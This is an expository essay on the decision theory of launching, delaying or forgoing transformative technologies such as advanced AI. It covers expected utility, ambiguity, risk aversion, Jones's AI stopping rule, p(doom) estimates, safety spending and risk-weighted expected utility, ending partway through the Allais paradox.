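# Delaying Transformative Technologies under Deep Uncertainty: The Decision Theory

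## The choice between launching, waiting and forgoing

Some new technologies could bring very large gains or an irreversible disaster, and nobody knows the odds of either. People facing such a technology can launch it by deploying it at full scale now, forgo it by restricting it permanently and keeping the status quo, or wait and decide later. Those who favour waiting often give uncertainty as their reason. Whether it is a good reason depends on how much waiting would reduce the uncertainty and what would be lost by waiting.

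A technology is transformative if it can change living standards or survival prospects for most of humanity. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have given the term the most attention. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone 2019) compares four definitions. One, by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper's own definition centers on practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example, since removing it now would disrupt health care and trade and very probably kill huge numbers of people. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) defines a transformative technology as one that works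 in every sector of the economy, raises the rate of growth and brings new risks. In its model, some sectors cannot return to the old technology after a disaster. Irreversibility makes the decision hard because people cannot easily try the technology and withdraw it at the first bad news.

Environmental economists studied this problem in the 1970s, before the AI debate, through decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could afterwards restore. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, wrote about what economists now call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The precautionary principle, which favours guarding against serious harm before scientists agree on how likely it is, brought a similar concern into environmental law. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued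 that even a very long delay in technological development could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction. Since March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, the argument has mostly been about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further than a pause and want a global ban on advanced AI and the research behind it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, whereas the disease kills slowly and a more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient survives long enough.

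### Probability and utility

The usual way to compare such options is expected utility theory. It needs two numbers for every possible outcome of an act. One is a probability, between 0 and 1, for how likely the outcome is if one performs the act. Many theorists read it as a degree of belief, so that a person can have a probability for something without having any statistics about it. The other is a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. Multiply each utility by its probability, add up the products, and the sum is the expected utility of the act:

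EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o given A, and U(o) is the utility of o. According to the theory, one should choose the act with the highest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The distances between utilities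 therefore matter as well as their order. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and changing them doesn't affect the decision.

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on its rivals, lists four main challenges to it: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. With an unprecedented technology, the first difficulty is usually with the probabilities.

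### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. Whoever launches a technology without precedent faces uncertainty in this sense. Readers tend to forget that Knight thought the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue, because the person forms an estimate and acts on it as on any other odds.

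Daniel Ellsberg found that many people bet in ways that no set of probabilities can explain. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in an undisclosed proportion. A bet on the right colour pays $100. Most people did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred the urn with known odds whether the bet was on red or black. These preferences are inconsistent because if the chance of drawing red from the other urn is below one half, the chance of drawing black must be above it. Ellsberg had collected these answers informally, but a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman supported them. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is now called ambiguity.

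Deep uncertainty is broader than ambiguity, where one at least knows that the ball will be red or black and that red pays. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Later authors cite *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND book on long-term policy, for the idea. In disputes about advanced AI, people often do not agree even on which outcomes are possible or how to value them.

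Not knowing what will happen is no evidence that things will go well, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who came close to arguing for AI from ignorance alone. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would bring. He inferred that every specific forecast about AI, including extinction, is only a distant possibility, and he urged Americans to "take the plunge". Alexander replied that if astronomers saw an alien ship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, and nobody would relax on that account. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a one percent probability would not help, because the items are not equally likely and one can always add more.

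Alexander is right about this, but his own rule for total ignorance, which gives any statement a probability of 50 percent, has the same weakness, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. (His estimate of a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction does not come from that rule. He presents it as a judgement reached after long thought.) Ignorance alone supports neither launching nor waiting. Cowen also argued separately that the long calm of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so nobody has the option of standing still. This claim concerns the value of the status quo, and one can accept it while rejecting the rest of his case.

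### What "reducing uncertainty" can mean

People who want to delay a technology often want to reduce uncertainty first. This can mean three different things, and Bostrom's heart patient can pursue each of them. She can narrow the range of possible outcomes by refusing the operation for good, which rules out both dying in surgery and gaining the years of health it could bring. She can learn which outcome would occur by having a scan that shows whether her heart can withstand the surgery, though the scan doesn't change her heart. Or she can make the bad outcome less likely by waiting for a safer surgical technique, though she may still know no more about her own case when she has the operation.

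The last two aims correspond to two ways of waiting. To wait and learn means delaying to find out whether the technology is dangerous, without changing it. To wait and repair means delaying to make it less likely to cause catastrophe. Knight's list of methods for dealing with uncertainty includes methods similar to all three aims: steering activity away from uncertain lines of business, better prediction, and control of the future. He regarded prediction and control as closely related, since the chief practical use of knowledge is control. A real research programme will often deliver some of both. But learning is useful only if bad news would change the decision, whereas repair is useful even to people who were going to launch anyway.

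Even a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average result and not about how widely results vary, can have reason to wait. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, and she still adopts the new technology gradually. Each year without a disaster lowers her estimate of the chance that one will come, and going slowly leaves fewer sectors trapped if one does.

### The four options in numbers

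Suppose the status quo has a utility of 10, a successful launch 100, and a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of all or nearly all future value, 0. Launching now carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. One period of delay lowers the utility of success to 95, because people go without the benefits in the meantime. Under "wait and learn", people use that period to run a perfect test, then launch the technology if it is safe and forgo it if it is dangerous. Under "wait and repair", they use the period to halve the risk, then launch.

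| Option | Possible results | Expected utility | Chance of catastrophe | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 or 0 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 10% | 30 |
| Forgo | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Wait and learn | 95 or 10 | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5 | 0% | 25.5 |
| Wait and repair | 95 or 0 | 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 0 = 90.25 | 5% | 20.7 |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. The other figures are illustrative, and treating the 10 percent as known leaves ambiguity aside. Economists who model AI also use illustrative figures. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calls his annual extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up" and uses them to show which assumptions matter.

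Wait and repair has the highest expected utility, a quarter of a point above launching immediately. Wait and learn ranks below an immediate launch even though it removes the chance of catastrophe entirely. In one case out of ten, the test replaces a catastrophe worth 0 with a status quo worth 10, which adds 1 to the expected utility. In the other nine, the delay reduces the value of success from 100 to 95, which subtracts 4.5. Repair involves the same loss of 4.5, but it also replaces catastrophe with a success worth 95 in a further 5 percent of cases, which adds 4.75. If the repair had reduced the risk only to 6 percent, its expected utility would have been 89.3, and launching immediately would have been better.

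The ranking therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to the status quo. A value of 10 implies that the gain from the present to success is nine times as large as the loss from the present to catastrophe, which many people would reject. If the status quo is valued at 50, "wait and learn" rises to 90.5, ahead of both repair and launch. Bostrom gives reasons for a lower value, pointing out that some 170,000 people die every day on the path without superintelligence and that this path has dangers of its own. Counting only the remaining life-years of people now alive, he compares 40 years without the technology to about 1,400 with it, and finds that an immediate launch is better than forgoing unless the chance of annihilation exceeds roughly 97 percent. With the status quo at 10 and success at 100, the corresponding threshold is 90 percent. Both thresholds are so high because the status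 quo is valued so little relative to success, and because the comparison leaves out waiting.

The assumed risk can matter just as much. In one version of Jones's model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and extra consumption loses its value only slowly. It is then optimal to run the AI for 40 years if the annual extinction risk is 1 percent, but to stop at once if the risk is 2 percent.

Forgoing has the smallest spread of the four options, zero, and by far the lowest expected utility. A ban that holds prevents the catastrophe that a launch might have caused, but it also prevents the success. Nobody learns from the ban whether the technology was dangerous, and the technology itself doesn't change, so if somebody lifts or evades the ban, the chance of catastrophe at launch is still 10 percent.

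A ban may not reduce the chance of catastrophe even while it lasts. Suppose that the status quo contains dangers that a successful launch would have ended, such as an engineered pandemic, and that its utility of 10 is the average of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of a world worth about 11.1. The ban then lowers the standard deviation of utility from 30 under a launch to 3.3, but catastrophe is exactly as likely as it would have been with a launch, and nobody has learned whether it will happen.

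## When a preference for less variance is rational

Someone might still prefer the ban because its results vary so little. Expected utility theory doesn't count that preference separately, because its formula has no term for spread. But people who accept the theory can consistently insure their houses, because the utilities they assign to money already reflect their caution.

### Curvature

Imagine a woman with an even chance of living on $20,000 or $80,000 a year. The average is $50,000. If each extra dollar does her less good than the one before, falling $30,000 below the average would hurt her more than rising $30,000 above it would help, and she would rather have $50,000 for certain. A graph of her utility against her income flattens as it rises. Mathematicians call such a curve concave, and Jensen's inequality is a theorem about concave curves:

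E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X])

If a person's utility function is concave, the expected utility of an uncertain amount can never exceed the utility of its probability-weighted average. If the function were a straight line, the two would be equal and she would be risk-neutral. Within expected utility theory, being risk-averse means having a concave utility function.

The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure income she likes exactly as much as the gamble. *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, a page on the history of economic thought, defines the risk premium as the gamble's average income minus its certainty equivalent. This premium is the most she would give up to avoid the risk. If her utility is the logarithm of her income, the certainty equivalent is $40,000 and the premium is $10,000. If her utility is −1 divided by her income, a curve that flattens faster, the certainty equivalent is $32,000 and the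 premium is $18,000.

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, gave economists a way to measure how sharply such a curve bends at a given level of wealth w:

r(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

The slope of the curve is u′, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility, so r is the same on any utility scale. Economists call r the Arrow-Pratt measure because Kenneth Arrow also arrived at it. Pratt also showed that if r falls with wealth, people will pay less to avoid a given gamble as they get richer, as Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) recount in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*. Relative risk aversion, usually written γ, is r multiplied by w. It is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the curve that flattens faster.

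For small gambles, the risk premium is approximately half the variance multiplied by r, so a risk-averse person has good reason to dislike variance in them. The approximation still works tolerably for the gamble between $20,000 and $80,000, where it gives a premium under log utility of $9,000 instead of the exact $10,000. But it greatly understates her aversion to ruin. For an even chance of $1 or $99,999, it gives a premium of about $25,000, when she would in fact give up nearly $49,700 of the $50,000 average to avoid the gamble.

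### Why variance is a poor measure of danger

Two prospects can have the same average and variance but different downside risk. Prospect A pays 1 with a probability of 10 percent and 11 otherwise. Prospect B pays 19 with a probability of 10 percent and 9 otherwise. Both have an average of 10 and a variance of 9, but the unlikely outcome is bad in A and good in B. Variance doesn't reflect this difference, but a person with log utility would value A the same as a certain 8.7 and B the same as a certain 9.7.

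In 1970 the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz offered a better definition of "riskier". Suppose X is a lottery ticket, and Y is the same ticket with some of its prizes replaced by lottery tickets, each worth as much on average as the prize it replaces. Y is then X plus noise, which makes it riskier by their definition. They proved that this definition is equivalent to two others. In the first, you can turn X into Y by moving probability from the middle towards the extremes without changing the average, which is called a mean-preserving spread. In the second, every risk-averse person likes X at least as much as Y. Moss, in *AEB 6182 Lecture IX*, presents these definitions as a way to avoid the weaknesses of variance.

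Their result is the best justification for preferring less spread, but it applies only when the averages are equal, and even then it leaves many pairs of prospects unranked. Neither A nor B is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so risk-averse people may disagree about which is better. Someone who has no use for anything above 11 would prefer A, which gives her 10 on average against 9.2 for B. Launching and forgoing a transformative technology will hardly ever have the same average, so the theorem alone cannot justify a ban.

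People sometimes compare prospects with unequal averages by scoring each one as its mean minus k times its variance. Suppose k is 0.021 and the choice is between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or 100. The sure 1 has no variance, so it scores 1. The gamble has a mean of 51 and a variance of 2,401, so it scores only about 0.6, even though it gives a better result than the sure 1 either way. Raising the top prize from 100 to 1,000 lowers the gamble's score to about −4,700. The rule violates dominance, the principle that an option with a better result in every case is the better option.

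No utility function that rises with the prize can produce such a ranking. Lecture notes from MIT explain why with the example of a person who receives extra consumption in every possible state of the world. The gift may well increase the variance of her consumption, but she still prefers to have it because she has more in every state. Ranking by mean and variance agrees with expected utility for every gamble only if utility is quadratic, and a risk-averse quadratic curve eventually turns downwards, which implies that people beyond a certain income want less money. Portfolio managers can often ignore this problem because ordinary returns stay within a moderate range and are roughly bell-shaped. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a better world and a 10 percent chance of extinction meets neither condition.

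Suppose, in the launch example, that people discover a success would be worth 1,000 instead of 100, while the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 percent. The standard deviation rises from 30 to 300, and someone who subtracts variance might now turn against the launch. Whatever one thinks of launching, this discovery cannot be a reason against it. (Some philosophers would give the worst outcomes more weight than expected utility theory allows, which one can do without breaking dominance.)

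### Whose risk, and risk to what

The case for curvature is strongest for one person's consumption. A second car is worth less to its owner than the first, and economists can estimate γ from how people save, work and buy insurance. It's less clear that additional years of life lose value in the same way. A patient may prefer 20 certain years to an even chance of 45 years or none, but a healthy sixtieth year is not obviously worth less than a healthy thirtieth.

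It is harder still to say whether the welfare of humanity as a whole has diminishing value. If every good life counts equally, value rises in proportion to the number of lives. Someone who holds this view can be very cautious about her own income but see no reason to accept fewer expected survivors in exchange for less variance. Others think that losing the last billion people would be far worse than losing the first, since it would also end human history. For them, value rises fastest near zero survivors. Both positions are coherent, but neither follows from how people insure their houses. And if the utilities already represent the full value of each outcome, as they did in the launch example, subtracting a penalty for their variance counts the same caution twice.

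*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how the answer depends on who is choosing. Let m be a person's annual chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the annual chance of human extinction. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies next year's utility by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two dangers are interchangeable to her. For a family line with birth rate b, the factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births just replace deaths, this reduces to 1 − M, because children make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. A planner who uses individuals' attitudes to their own deaths as a guide to extinction risk may therefore take that risk too lightly.

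### Jones's stopping rule

The economist Charles Jones built the best-known model in which the curvature of utility determines how much extinction risk to accept. He circulated it as a working paper in 2023 and published it in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the working paper's simple version, society runs a powerful AI for T years and then switches it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the annual risk of extinction. Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c for ever.

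There are N people, each with a utility of u(c) a year, and extinction has a utility of zero. Future utility is discounted at a rate ρ, which makes an endless stream of u(c) worth u(c)/ρ today. Expected utility is then

EU = e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

To find the best T, consider running the AI for a moment longer. At an annual rate, the cost is a probability δ of losing u(c). The gain is an increase in consumption of g × c, and each unit of it adds u′(c) to utility. It pays to continue until the two are equal:

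δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The population size N and the discount rate ρ multiply the loss and the gain equally, so they cancel and don't affect the decision in this version.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts those dollars into a multiple of annual consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

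With growth of 10 percent and an annual risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. A year of life is worth 6, so the AI should run. As people get richer, a further percentage point of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. When v(c) reaches 10, the AI should stop. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, for which Jones uses the form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

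The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that v equals 6 at today's consumption, which he sets at 1. With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so for v to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, and a 57 percent increase is enough.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Cumulative risk of extinction |
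|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the AI should not run at all, whatever the value of γ. The best running time falls steeply between 1 and 2 percent, but without a sudden jump. With log utility, it is 20 years at a risk of 1.25 percent and reaches zero at about 1.67 percent. A delay that cut the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 would turn a technology not worth starting into one worth using for 40 years. Jones remarks that it may be best to hold the AI back while its risk can still be lowered.

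The assumed value of a year of life, 6 years of consumption, matters as much as the risk. In a later paper, Jones uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which lowers that value to about 4.5. At an annual risk of 2 percent, someone with log utility would then run the AI for five years, and someone with γ = 2 for about ten months. The verdict of "stop at once" therefore depends on which year's consumption data one uses. It also depends on whose consumption one uses. With γ = 2, a person living on half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would want the AI to run for more than five years at the same 2 percent risk. Most of the world's people are poorer than the average American, so a planner acting for them would accept more risk in exchange for growth.

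The simple model also leaves out the ordinary growth that would continue without the AI. Including it gives people more to lose. With log utility and ordinary growth at a rate g₀, the stopping rule becomes v(c) + g₀/ρ = g/δ, where ρ is the discount rate. If ordinary growth is 2 percent and the discount rate is 1 percent, g₀/ρ equals 2, and the time the AI runs before it is stopped falls from 40 years to 20. If the discount rate is 0.5 percent, g₀/ρ equals 4, and there is no reason to switch the AI on.

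### Infinite wealth and longer lives

When γ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, a person's annual utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption (c = 1) and can't reach 7 at any level of wealth. If AI made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow, their utility would rise by one-sixth, whereas extinction would reduce it from 6 to 0. Setting aside ordinary growth, the planner should therefore refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because (1 − 1/7) × 7 = 6.

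Jones's second model puts time back in and allows for ordinary growth. People now decide once and for all whether to adopt the AI, which carries a single risk of killing everyone at the start. Adoption is better as long as that risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the discounted welfare of everyone who lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Future utility loses 2 percent of its value a year, half of it from mortality. With AI, growth is either 10 percent or infinite, and mortality either stays the same or halves. Jones finds these cutoffs:

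| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | Infinite growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite growth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite growth raises the acceptable risk by barely two percentage points. The cutoff of 7.1 percent is half of one in seven, because people without AI would also be getting richer and moving towards the same ceiling. Near log utility there is no such protection, and Jones finds it unappealing that almost any risk short of certain extinction then becomes acceptable. (Unbounded utility causes worse trouble than this when the stakes have no limit.)

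The ceiling does not limit the value of longer lives, because they add years of utility and need not make any single year better. Halving mortality lowers the rate at which the future loses value from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes that future worth a third more. That gain justifies accepting a 25 percent risk of extinction even if nobody becomes any richer, and this 25 percent makes up most of each figure in the last two columns when γ is 2 or 3. Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent also comes from counting life-years.

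Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the future loses only 0.55 percent of its value a year without AI, the cutoff for an infinite-growth AI with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a longer future is at stake. If the same AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 percent, because the future then loses only 0.05 percent of its value a year, which makes it about eleven times as valuable.

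This result comes partly from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster. He also gives an example without permanent growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives. A planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for that. Doubling lifespans still doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner counts every extra life-year at full value, whereas extra consumption has strongly diminishing returns in this model.

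harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, tests what happens without that asymmetry. The post supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, which makes a risk of 52 percent acceptable if value is proportional to the number of people. Using the logarithm of the population lowers the figure to 36 percent, and using a utility function with a ceiling lowers it to 8 percent. The logarithmic version is unreliable, because it sets today's population at 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A world whose population never grew would then be worth no more than extinction. The last version is sounder, and it shows how much rests on the straight line. If extra people add little value once there are eight billion, the exception for longer lives largely disappears, and a planner is about as cautious as when AI brings wealth alone.

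### How much better than death is an ordinary life?

Extinction has a utility of zero in all these models. The zero point is arbitrary, but the results depend on how far above it an ordinary life today sits, which Jones sets with his value of 6. People who also care whether humanity continues after their own deaths would want a larger gap. If that concern doubled the value of a year of life to 12, running the AI for even a single day would not be worth it at an annual risk of 1 percent.

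The most cautious result in this literature depends on a much larger gap. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner should accept from an AI that takes over key decisions and runs a fully automated economy. ("P(doom)" is the popular name for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or a comparable disaster.) In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. On these assumptions, the planner should develop the AI only if the risk is below 0.28 percent. With log utility the limit is 45 percent, and with γ = 2 it is about one in 87,000.

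Growiec and Prettner give life at bare subsistence the same utility as death, but their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which puts subsistence at about a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, roughly seventy times Jones's figure of 6. Using Jones's figure, which corresponds to living at 16 times subsistence, and keeping their growth and discount rates raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent therefore results mostly from the assumption about subsistence, though some people cite it as a consequence of ordinary risk aversion.

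Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what safety is worth are more robust. They find that even with log utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With a year of life worth 6, the figure is still about 80 percent. It is so high partly because growth of 30 percent a year would soon make even a fifth of one's consumption very large. They also warn that they use one number, γ, both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity should bear, and nobody knows whether the same number fits both.

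### Spending on safety

So far the planner could only accept or refuse a given risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer without delaying it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

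How much of that $100,000 one should really spend depends on whether the money does any good. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is now the one-time risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with cautious guesses of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, which justify spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

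His full model gives a much larger answer. In the baseline, γ is 2 and people face a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as their own, the share rises to 29.5 percent.

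These figures depend on how effective safety spending is, and nobody has good evidence about that. Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges he chose, and he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number. But the case for spending something substantial follows from the value people already place on their own lives, provided that the money reduces the risk. It doesn't require a special dislike of variance, or even concern for people not yet born.

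### When nobody knows the risk

Jones's rule takes the annual risk as known. Uncertainty about that risk does not change the expected utility of a single launch. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, a launch has the same expected utility as it would with a known chance of 10 percent.

When the danger builds up over time, uncertainty about its size counts in the AI's favour. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, so that it averages 1 percent. Over 40 years, humanity is certain to survive in the first case and has a 45 percent chance in the second, for an average of 72 percent. With a known annual risk of 1 percent, the chance of survival would be 67 percent. Jensen's inequality applies again, but with the opposite effect, because the graph of survival against annual risk curves the other way.

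This uncertainty can drastically change Jones's stopping rule. If people have to fix the running time in advance, someone with log utility should now never stop the AI, because there is an even chance that it is perfectly safe and her gains have no ceiling. With γ = 2, which makes utility bounded, the best running time rises only from 4.5 to 5 years. Bounded utility makes the decision less sensitive to how the probabilities are spread around their average, which is a practical argument for using it when people disagree about the probabilities. The uncertainty itself is not a reason against running the AI in either case.

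A regulator may also not know how quickly research can make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who wants to promise both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay, so that no rival overtakes. In the paper's main scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. At the expected pace of safety research, making it safe enough would take at least 17 months of work with all of a laboratory's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months. If research turns out to be less than 57 percent as productive as expected, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the regulator has to decide which promise to break if research is too slow.

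Every planner in these models also chooses for everyone, whereas companies choose for themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work. Once the market is large enough, the firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Such firms could share the planner's utility function, including its curvature, and still launch a technology that the planner would forgo.

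## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Under expected utility theory, a planner who has put everything she values into her utilities has no further way to be cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks rationality permits further caution. Two people may agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, yet disagree about whether a chance of the best outcome makes up for the chance of a poor one. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, these people have different attitudes to risk, which she represents separately from utility and probability.

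Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives the example of someone with a dull but stable job, which has a utility of 4, who could join a start-up instead. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7, so its expected utility is 4.01. The same figure can be calculated by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible gain multiplied by its probability. She is sure of at least 1, has an 80 percent chance of gaining 3 more, a 30 percent chance of another 2 and a 1 percent chance of another 1, and 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. Buchak allows her to replace these probabilities with weights that reflect her attitude to risk. If she squares them, the 80 percent chance gets a weight of 0.64 and the 30 percent chance a weight of 0.09. The start-up then scores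 about 3.1, which is less than 4, so she keeps her job.

In general, if the possible utilities of an act A, from worst to best, are u₁ to uₙ, then

REU(A) = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The risk function r turns these probabilities into weights. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p^k with k above 1, worse outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and better ones get less, and a larger k means more caution. Improving an outcome can never lower the score, so the rule satisfies dominance, unlike rules that subtract variance.

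This caution is different from having a curved utility function. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. One nature reserve is certain to show her 49 new species. Another will show her 100 or none, with equal probability, depending on whether the migration has started. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the second reserve because it offers 50 new species on average, but many people would think it sensible to choose the first. With a risk function of p^k, she chooses the first if k exceeds 1.03.

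### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that expected utility theory cannot accommodate. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which the organisers draw at random:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
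| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A but C to D, and no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Preferring B to A implies that an 11 percent chance of a million adds more utility than a 10 percent chance of five million combined with a 1 percent chance of nothing, while preferring C to D implies that it adds less.

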